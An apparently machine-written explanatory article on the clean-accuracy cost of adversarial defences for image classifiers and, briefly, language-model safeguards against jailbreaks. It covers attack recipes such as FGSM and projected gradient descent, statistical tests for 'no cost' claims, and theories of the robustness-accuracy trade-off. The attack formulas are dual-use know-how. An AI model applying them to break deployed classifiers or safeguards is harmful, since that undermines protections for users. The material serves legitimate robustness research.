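# The clean-accuracy cost of adversarial defences, and how to test whether a defended model matches its undefended baseline

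## What is the clean cost of a defence, and what does a claim of "no cost" assert?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model fail. Adversarial defences are methods for making such failures rarer by changing the model's training, inputs or outputs. Many of them also make the model somewhat worse on clean inputs, which no attacker has altered. That loss is the clean cost of the defence. Some researchers report that the defence they propose has no clean cost, a claim that can mean several things.

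### Attacks and the two kinds of accuracy

The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a faint pattern to an image and so changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave it. A person sees no difference between the two pictures, but the classifier's answer went from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the case. The recipe fits on one line:

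x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss, which training minimises. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so each value moves by ε. In the panda example ε was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Such a small change can matter because an image has so many pixels. If a unit in the network has n input weights of average magnitude m, shifts of ε that all push its activation the same way change it by εmn, which grows with n while ε stays tiny.

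The number ε is the perturbation budget, the most that the attacker may change. It is part of the threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines as a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, nobody could refute a claim of robustness. The most common budget for images caps the change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the cap is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. On the larger ImageNet, it is usually 4/255. Researchers pick these values so that the changes don't alter an image's true label. A precise limit makes the experiment precise, although Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect it.

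A model's clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that it gets right. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. On *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, the top CIFAR-10 model at the time had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is much harder to measure than clean accuracy. Checking every permitted perturbation is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count the items that survive. The count is an upper bound, because a better attack might break more. The usual attack suite is AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two increase the loss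 in repeated small steps, a third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in nearly every case, often by more than 10%. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench.

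Measuring clean accuracy only requires running the model on test items and counting its correct answers, so a claim about it is a statistical question that enough data can settle. A later attack can still refute a claim about robustness, because testing robustness requires a search for the worst case.

### Four families of defence

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to the training data to teach the model to label them correctly. In an early version, Goodfellow and colleagues took half the training loss from clean images and half from attacked ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial training therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy on clean images, and any reduction has to be measured.

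Input purification cleans the input before passing it to the unchanged model. A diffusion purifier, for instance, adds noise to an image to mask the attacker's pattern, then removes the noise with a generative model. This process can also remove fine detail from the image.

A defence that uses detection with abstention declines to answer when an input looks hostile. Its clean cost comes from false alarms, so it depends on where the operator sets the threshold. Carlini and colleagues recommend a ROC curve for such systems, which shows how false alarms trade off against missed attacks as the threshold moves.

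The clean performance of a chat model or agent is its score on benign tasks, since it has no single clean accuracy as an image classifier does. Refusing a harmless request lowers that score. Safeguards around language models screen prompts and answers for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get help the model would otherwise refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a clean cost for one such system of 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai, or about 19 conversations. The system in its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of production traffic.

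### The clean difference

For all four families the quantity of interest is the clean difference:

Δ = clean accuracy of the defended model − clean accuracy of the undefended baseline

The undefended baseline is the model or system without the defence, ideally the same in every other respect. Δ is the defended model's clean accuracy minus the baseline's, in percentage points. The clean cost is −Δ, so if accuracy drops from 95% to 92%, Δ is −3 and the clean cost is 3 points. The literature uses both signs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 defended classifiers, reports Δ. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of purifiers placed in front of an AI agent, reports the clean cost.

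A paper that reports only the defended model's clean accuracy does not give Δ. Bunzel finds that the baseline figure is almost always missing, and gives the example of a robust model with 84% clean accuracy, where a reader cannot tell whether the defence lowered accuracy by 2 points or 10.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues asked authors to publish at least the clean accuracy of their defences. They reasoned that if attacks are very unlikely, and errors under attack are not especially harmful, then *any* drop in clean accuracy may be too much. Suppose, for illustration, that one input in a thousand is an attack, and that a defence lowers accuracy by 3 points on clean inputs but raises it by 60 points on attacked ones. Over a million inputs, it adds about 30,000 errors and prevents 600, so it is worthwhile only if an error under attack does at least about 50 times the harm of an ordinary one.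 This is true of some systems, but many probably don't meet that condition. A claim of "no clean cost" is attractive because it makes this calculation unnecessary.

### A little statistical vocabulary

An experiment can only estimate the true Δ. Suppose a team trains a classifier several times with a defence and several times without, and the defended runs average 0.4 points lower in clean accuracy. The estimate of Δ is −0.4 points. Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the data), so repeating the experiment would give a different estimate. Suppose the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is also 0.4 points.

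The null hypothesis is the assumption being tested, in this case that the true Δ is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. A normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.32. Welch's t-test, the common choice for comparing two such averages, refines the calculation for small samples. The team fixes a cut-off in advance, called the significance level and usually set at 0.05. Since 0.32 is above it, the result is "not significant". This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 32% chance of being true, or even that it is likely. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation assumes the hypothesis is true and so cannot give its probability.

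A 95% confidence interval contains every value of Δ that the same test would not reject at the 0.05 level. Here it runs from −1.2 to 0.4. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value in the long run, but that percentage is a property of the method, not of any single interval. The interval is more useful to the team than the p-value because it shows that the test rules out neither zero change nor a loss of a full point.

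Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. For a test of difference, the positive conclusion is that a difference exists. This experiment would detect a true 1-point loss in clean accuracy about 70% of the time, but a half-point loss only about 24% of the time.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of these ideas were widespread, even among people with advanced statistical training.

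### Three claims under one phrase

"The defence has no clean cost" can stand for any of these claims:

1. The experiment detected no difference in clean accuracy.
2. The difference is smaller than a stated amount, in either direction.
3. The defended model is not worse by more than a stated amount.

The second is a claim of equivalence and the third a claim of non-inferiority. Both need a margin, δ, the largest difference that will count as negligible, and the researcher has to fix it before seeing the data. Medical regulators have long experience with the distinction. In a draft guideline, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) separates the claims by where the 95% confidence interval lies. Non-inferiority requires the whole interval to lie above −δ. Equivalence requires it to lie between −δ and +δ. (The formal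 test behind equivalence, known as TOST, consists of two one-sided tests.)

Either claim can hold without the other, as four invented results with a margin of 1 point show. The first is the team's result from above.

| Estimated Δ | 95% interval | No difference detected? | Equivalence shown? | Non-inferiority shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −1.2 to 0.4 | yes | no | no |
| −0.4 | −0.6 to −0.2 | no | yes | yes |
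| +1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | no | no | yes |
| +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | yes | yes | yes |

The team can truthfully write that it detected no difference, but it has not ruled out a loss of more than a point. With sixteen times as many runs, the standard error would shrink to a quarter of its size. If the estimate stayed at −0.4, the result would match the second row, a real loss that is small enough to ignore by the team's own standard. The team could then no longer say it detected no difference, but it could claim both equivalence and non-inferiority. In the third row, the defended model is better by too much to count as equivalent, which doesn't matter if the only question is whether the defence does harm. Non-inferiority is usually the claim that matters for a deployment decision.

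Lin and colleagues' paper contains examples of all of these. They put a fast diffusion purifier in front of an agent that picks products from web-shop pages. Over 200 clean pages, the purifier lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 6.5. The interval includes zero, so by the usual standard there is no detected difference, but a loss of 6 points would also fit the data. They report this loss and its interval without testing it against a margin, but they do test other results against margins. On questions about text in photographs, they confirm that two other purifiers lower clean accuracy by less than 8 points, which is a claim of non-inferiority. They also confirm that removing one component of their main purifier changes its *robust* accuracy by less than 5 points, which is a claim of equivalence.

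Other papers report no test. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) reports that its method "preserves, and slightly improves" clean accuracy, citing figures such as 74.90% without the defence and 75.09% with it on ImageNet. These estimates of Δ may well be right, but without intervals a reader cannot tell which of the three claims they would support.

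The best evidence on how often authors move from the first claim to the others comes from psychology. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles. They estimate that 76% to 85% of the articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. The rate in machine learning may be higher or lower, but the temptation is at least as strong, because the easiest way to fail to detect a difference is to run a small experiment with noisy results.

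The second and third claims are only as informative as their margins. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* describes the margin in a drug trial as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable given the new treatment's other benefits, such as better safety or lower cost. The same description fits defences almost word for word, with robustness as the benefit. Losing "less than 8 points" of clean accuracy could be a good result for an agent under constant attack, but for a photo-sorting app that nobody attacks, the same claim allows a loss large enough to make the product fail.

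## Why does adversarial training lower accuracy on clean inputs?

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss J(θ, x, y) small on the training examples. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget ε:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ of J(θ, x′, y) ], where ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

E is the average over the data, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the change to the input. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) credit this min-max form to Madry and colleagues, who solve the inner maximisation by projected gradient descent. This attack takes several small steps that each raise the loss, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. The outer minimisation is an ordinary training update on the attacked images.

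The unaltered image x is one of the permitted x′, so the worst-case loss is never lower than the clean loss, and reducing it also limits the clean loss without necessarily minimising it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ordinary training would reach the lowest possible clean loss, which adversarial training could at best match. With limited data, adversarial training can do better on clean images, as it did in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. On photographs it usually does worse, and Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) still call the trade-off persistent in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*. Researchers have looked for the cause in the data distribution, the training objective and the number of examples.

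### Weak features that an attacker can reverse

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an artificial task in which the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first is a strong feature, equal to y with probability p and to −y otherwise. The other d are weak features, each drawn independently from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

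With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 is far more reliable, because its mean is still 0.03y but its standard deviation is only 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The average has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of zero, so a classifier that predicts the label from the average's sign is right on 99.87% of clean inputs. Using the strong feature as well would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

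An attacker who can move every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy from 99.87% to 0.13%. The same attack can't flip the strong feature, whose two values are +1 and −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. On clean inputs, its accuracy is 4.9 points lower than the averaging classifier's.

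Could a cleverer classifier have both? Write e for a classifier's clean error rate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that when ε is at least 2η, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − e has robust accuracy of at most

e · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

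The factor of 19 arises because the strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. Consider an attacked input with label +1 whose strong feature is right. Its weak features now follow the distribution of class −1, so a classifier can't distinguish it from a clean input of class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. If the classifier predicts +1 for both, it gets the attacked input right and the clean one wrong. A small increase in error on such clean inputs can therefore raise robust accuracy by up to 19 times as much.

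Adversarial training finds the robust solution here. Tsipras and colleagues show that when the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 4/√d), ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%, while the min-max objective gives an accuracy of p on both. The drop in clean accuracy comes entirely from the data distribution. Neither unlimited training data nor a larger model would reduce it, because the theorem covers every classifier.

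Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a related result for a model closer to current practice, a transformer with simplified attention that learns each new task from examples in its prompt. Clean accuracy again falls even with unlimited data. The reason is easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated. If feature i has mean μᵢ (times the label) and variance λᵢ, the best clean classifier gives it weight μᵢ/λᵢ. The best robust classifier gives it weight μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ), where τ grows with the size of the perturbation the attacker is allowed. Adding τ barely changes the weight of a high-variance feature but sharply reduces the weight of a low-variance one.

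Suppose there are two features, one with mean 1 and variance 1, the other with mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The classifier that does best on clean inputs relies heavily on the second feature and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move the input a distance of 0.25 cuts that to about 50%. The classifier that does best under this attack is right about 80% of the time when attacked, but only 89% of the time on clean inputs. If the two variances were equal, both classifiers would weight the features in the same proportions and robustness would not lower clean accuracy, an exception that also appears in Kumano's theory.

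### Non-robust features in real images

These results are relevant to real images only if those images contain similar strong and weak features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that they do. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, meaning that it tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to each input. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. In the task above, each weak feature is non-robust because its average falls from 0.03 on clean inputs to −0.03 under attack. The strong feature's average falls only from 0.90 to 0.84, so it is robustly useful.

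To test for such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class at random for each CIFAR-10 training image. They perturbed each image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then labelled it with that class. An image that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "ship". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on normal images with their normal labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for ordinary training. The perturbations were the only consistent link between the training images and their labels, so they must contain patterns that also help classify normal images.

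The perturbations might also slightly alter the robust features, and Gabriel Goh, a commentator on the work, found that this could account for a small amount of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses this by choosing the new class based on the old one (all cats become ships, for example), so anything the classifier learned from the visible cat would lead it to the wrong answer on normal images. The classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on normal images.

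The experiment has held up well. The online journal *Distill* published responses from several research groups, and *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even the initially sceptical groups replicated and extended the findings. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical images. These results make a loss of clean accuracy plausible, because adversarial training discourages a model from using patterns that work on clean inputs, but they don't show how large the loss is. A classifier that gets 63.3% from non-robust features alone may gain much less from them once it also has the robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that in very similar settings a single classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

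Later work has disputed how much non-robust features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that these features are not truly useful, because they do not stay useful when a model is trained in other ways. This objection bears more on the nature of the features than on the loss of clean accuracy, which researchers mostly measure on classifiers trained with labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", adversarial examples that make no direct use of non-robust features, which Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. Fixing such a bug should not in itself lower clean accuracy, so the more common these bugs are, the less of the accuracy loss is inevitable.

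*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies clean test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and traces the ordinary models' mistakes to non-robust features that point to the wrong class. Adversarial training therefore fixes some mistakes on clean images and introduces others, and accuracy falls because it usually introduces more than it fixes.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a rival explanation based on network capacity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping directions. The overlaps cause little interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until the interference adds up to a wrong answer. In a toy network with 100 features to store in 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the number of features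 represented. If robustness requires less superposition, a network of a given size can represent fewer features, which could lower clean accuracy. Gorton and Lewis also interpret the perturbations in the relabelling experiment as interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in their own right.

Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from real networks. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, had internal activations that were easier to break down into separate features, as the theory predicts. But nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a real network, so they could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness. The claim that lost capacity lowers clean accuracy is still an argument rather than an experimental result.

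### The weight on robustness in the objective

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, approach the problem through the objective. Their starting point is an identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the clean error rate. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can change the classifier's answer. The RobustBench model mentioned earlier, with 92.23% clean and 66.58% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 7.77% and a boundary error of 25.65%.

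The identity does not imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero. To show that they can conflict, Zhang and colleagues take points spread evenly along a line, with a true label that flips every ε. The perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50% each. In this example the attacker moves points to places where the true label is different, which researchers try to exclude when they choose a budget for images.

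Zhang and colleagues then turn the two terms into a training method called TRADES:

min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output and L is a loss that measures disagreement. The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second penalises the largest change in output that an attacker can cause, and doesn't involve the label. The weight 1/λ sets how much clean accuracy the model gives up for stability. At a weight of zero, only the clean loss remains. In the striped example, an extremely large weight leads to the classifier that always predicts "positive", because no attack can change a constant output.

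On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, part of their sweep over the weight came out as follows:

| Weight (1/λ) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6. These robust figures come from a 20-step gradient attack, and a stronger suite such as AutoAttack would probably give lower ones. On MNIST, the same range of weights lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, from 99.41% to 99.16%, probably because the task is easier, as Zhang and colleagues suggest.

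The objective therefore determines part of the drop in clean accuracy, because whoever sets the weight in it chooses how much accuracy to give up. But the same settings of that weight lower clean accuracy forty times as much on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, so something about the data or the model must also affect the size of the drop.

Recent work suggests that some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied the training images closest to the decision boundary, defined as those that an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget could make the model misclassify. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training barely changed robust accuracy and, at a suitable strength, raised clean accuracy. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images badly damaged robustness. Their explanation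 is that full-strength attacks on borderline images act mainly as noise and make the decision boundary needlessly complicated. The trials were small and used only one dataset and one architecture.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. In a simple two-class model, adding hard examples to adversarial training steadily lowers both clean and robust accuracy, although it raises clean accuracy on hard test examples.

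### Too few examples to pin down the answer

If attacks on images are too small for a person to notice, then people show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) take this as a reason to doubt that the data distribution causes the loss of accuracy. A lack of flexibility also seems unlikely to be the cause, because deep networks can fit even random labels. Tsipras and colleagues had already addressed the human example, noting that machine-learning models beat humans on some benchmarks, possibly because the models rely on brittle features that humans ignore. If so, the example shows only that human-level accuracy is compatible with robustness.

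Raghunathan and colleagues show that clean accuracy can fall even when the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust and every added example is correctly labelled. Their example is a linear regression with three inputs. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃ and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with label 1. Many linear rules fit this point. The learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a stand-in for how real training methods favour some rules over others. That rule is y = x₃, which leaves out x₁.

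After we add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 1, the smallest rule that fits both points is y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃. This rule includes half of the true x₁ effect but adds a false x₂ effect. Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in the population. If the inputs are uncorrelated and x₁ and x₂ have mean squares λ₁ and λ₂, the mean squared error is λ₁ before the addition and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 after it. When λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the error falls from 1 to 0.5. When λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, adding the correctly labelled point raises the error from 1 to 2.75.

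Their general theorem splits the change into two parts. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the inputs (here simply λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ on the diagonal). Let v be the part of the true rule that the added points newly determine, and w the part that remains undetermined. Then

error before − error after = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

The first term is the benefit of the new information and is never negative. The second can be negative when fitting the new points moves the learned rule away from the true rule in directions that the data don't yet determine. With λ₂ = 10, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, which sum to −1.75, the loss in the example. If Σ is the identity matrix, all directions matter equally, so the second term is zero and extra points can't raise the error. The second term is also zero if the points together determine the whole rule. In the example, adding a third point such as (0, 1, 0) with label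 0 would determine the rule and reduce the error to zero.

Adversarial training adds perturbed copies of the training examples. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate their effect with a curve-fitting problem in which the true function is a staircase. With a few training points, a smooth fit is close to a straight line and does well almost everywhere. The perturbed copies show that the staircase is flat around each point. A curve forced through all of them follows the steps where the data are dense but strays far from the staircase where they are sparse.

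In this account, the drop in clean accuracy comes from limited data, together with a mismatch between the rules the learner prefers and the errors that matter, so it should shrink with more data. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images. They take this as a sign that the gap might vanish with infinite data.

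Tsipras and colleagues had run a similar experiment two years earlier and found the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, the improvement shrank, and eventually adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

The two results are easier to reconcile if the gap can grow before it shrinks. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, prove that this can happen in simple models and work out when more data begin to close the gap. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies the clean accuracy of the robust model itself and finds that more data can raise it, lower it, or lower it and then raise it. Raghunathan and colleagues describe related work in which the outcome depends on the attacker's strength. Against a weak attacker, the gap grows, then shrinks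 and disappears, but against an attacker strong enough to change the true label, it never closes. A gap that shrinks over the range of one dataset is therefore weak evidence about its eventual size.

Robust accuracy also needs more examples, so a dataset that is large enough for an ordinary classifier may be too small for a robust one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, in a simple model, robust learning can take far more data than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. Kumano finds a similar gap when a model learns from examples in its prompt. Clean prediction needs one example, while robust prediction needs a number that grows like √d, where d is the number of input features, to get equally close to the best achievable error.

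The strongest recent argument that robustness does not inherently require a large loss of clean accuracy comes from Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They compare the decision boundaries of the best robust classifier and the best clean classifier for two classes, with no restriction on the boundary's shape. The distance between the boundaries is at most a constant times ε if the clean boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Because the two classes are almost equally likely near the clean boundary, a small shift reduces accuracy only slightly, and this loss fades as ε shrinks.

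Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier impossibility results, which they describe as applying to linear classifiers, although the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier. The two theorems are compatible for two reasons. First, Morris and colleagues assume that the data have smooth densities, while the strong feature in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task takes only two values. Second, the constants in Morris and colleagues' theorem depend on the data and can grow with the number of input dimensions, so a small ε doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy if a perturbation of that size can make 10,000 weak features favour the wrong class. Their result also extends to finite samples, provided that the number of examples is at least of the order of (1/ε) to the power 1.5d. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, this number has thousands of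 digits.

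## Can the loss be avoided?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the loss of clean accuracy on images comes from current training methods, not from the images. They prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes lie far enough apart, and they measure the distances between classes in four datasets.

### Classes further apart than an attack can reach

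The distance between two images here is the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure as the attacker's budget. For each training image, Yang and colleagues found the closest training image with a different label, and they did the same for each test image against the training set. The smallest distances, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values, were:

| Dataset | Budget ε | Training to training | Test to training |
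|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

On CIFAR-10, even the closest pair of training images with different labels differs by 54 steps in some pixel value. The usual attack can change each value by only 8 steps, so it could turn two images into the same image only if they were within 16 steps of each other. In all four datasets, images with different labels are more than twice the attack's limit apart. The margin is smallest on SVHN, where the closest pair is 1.5 times that distance apart. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a handful of bad examples, such as identical images with different labels.

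Suppose that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. A clean input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so its classification stays the same. The classifier therefore has 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against any attack budget below r.

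Nobody can build it, however, because finding "the nearest class" would require every image that could ever belong to each class, including those nobody has collected. With only the training images, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour search, and the measurements don't guarantee that a new image of a cat is closer to a training image of a cat than to one of a ship.

Yang and colleagues also checked that ordinary network architectures can represent such a classifier. They let the training procedure use the test images, and the resulting CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on them. This removes the hard part of the problem, which is generalising to new images. In their normal experiments, adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 83.51% on the test images. This gap was 16 points, compared with 6 for ordinary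 training, and adversarial training's gap in robust accuracy was 50 points. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

If so, standard tools for better generalisation should shrink the loss. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, their most accurate robust model with dropout had 95.19% clean accuracy, 1.5 points below an undefended model with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the equivalent figures were 86.43% and 93.87%, a gap of 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between methods mean little.

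### The conflict with the impossibility result

This proof doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their artificial task overlap. The weak features follow normal distributions, which have no outer limit, and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class. The attacker can also move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not describe images, where attack budgets are small compared with the distances between classes.

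Their measurements support this less than they appear to, because a finite sample can look well separated even when the classes overlap. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the artificial task, which has 10,000 weak features, and use a budget of 0.06. Two examples differ by a random amount in every feature, and the distance between them is the largest of those 10,000 differences. By a rough calculation, the closest pair with opposite labels would be about 4.4 apart, more than 70 times the budget. The sample would easily pass the separation test, yet the theorem would still limit every classifier's accuracy on new examples.

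Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. They argue that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets, but a sample from the artificial task would contain none either. An accurate and robust image classifier plausibly exists, especially given how well people do, but these distances don't establish that. It is more practical to look at how far changes to the training or the system have reduced the loss in clean accuracy.

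### More data, with labels from an ordinary model

Robust self-training addresses the shortage of examples. It trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses that classifier to label a large unlabelled set, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. The new labels keep the robust classifier close to the ordinary one on typical inputs, even though some of them are wrong.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training does not raise clean error in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. Their three-input example, where the true rule was y = x₁ + x₃, shows why. The added point raised the error to 2.75 by giving x₂ a false weight. Unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies much more than x₁, so mistakes in its weight add more to the error. Among the rules that fit both labelled points, robust self-training picks the one whose predictions on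 typical inputs are closest to the ordinary rule's. That rule is y = (10/11)x₁ + (1/11)x₂ + x₃, with an error of 0.09. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that the method also removes most of the gap in the staircase problem.

For CIFAR-10, the extra images came from a collection of 80 million small pictures. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how a classifier with an eleventh class, for pictures of anything else, selected 50,000 likely examples of each of the ten classes. Raghunathan and colleagues then compared training with and without these 500,000 images, measuring robust accuracy with a 20-step gradient attack at 8/255:

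| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raise both kinds of accuracy. Compared with the undefended model in the first row, the clean difference for adversarial training improves from −7.9 points to −3.4. But the extra images also improve the undefended model, so the difference of −4.6 points between the two models trained with them is a better estimate of the loss caused by the defence. More data removed a large part of the loss, but the theorem's no-loss result did not hold on real images.

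Whether clean accuracy falls also depends on the type of attack. When the attacker could only rotate and shift the image, adversarial training slightly raised clean accuracy, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

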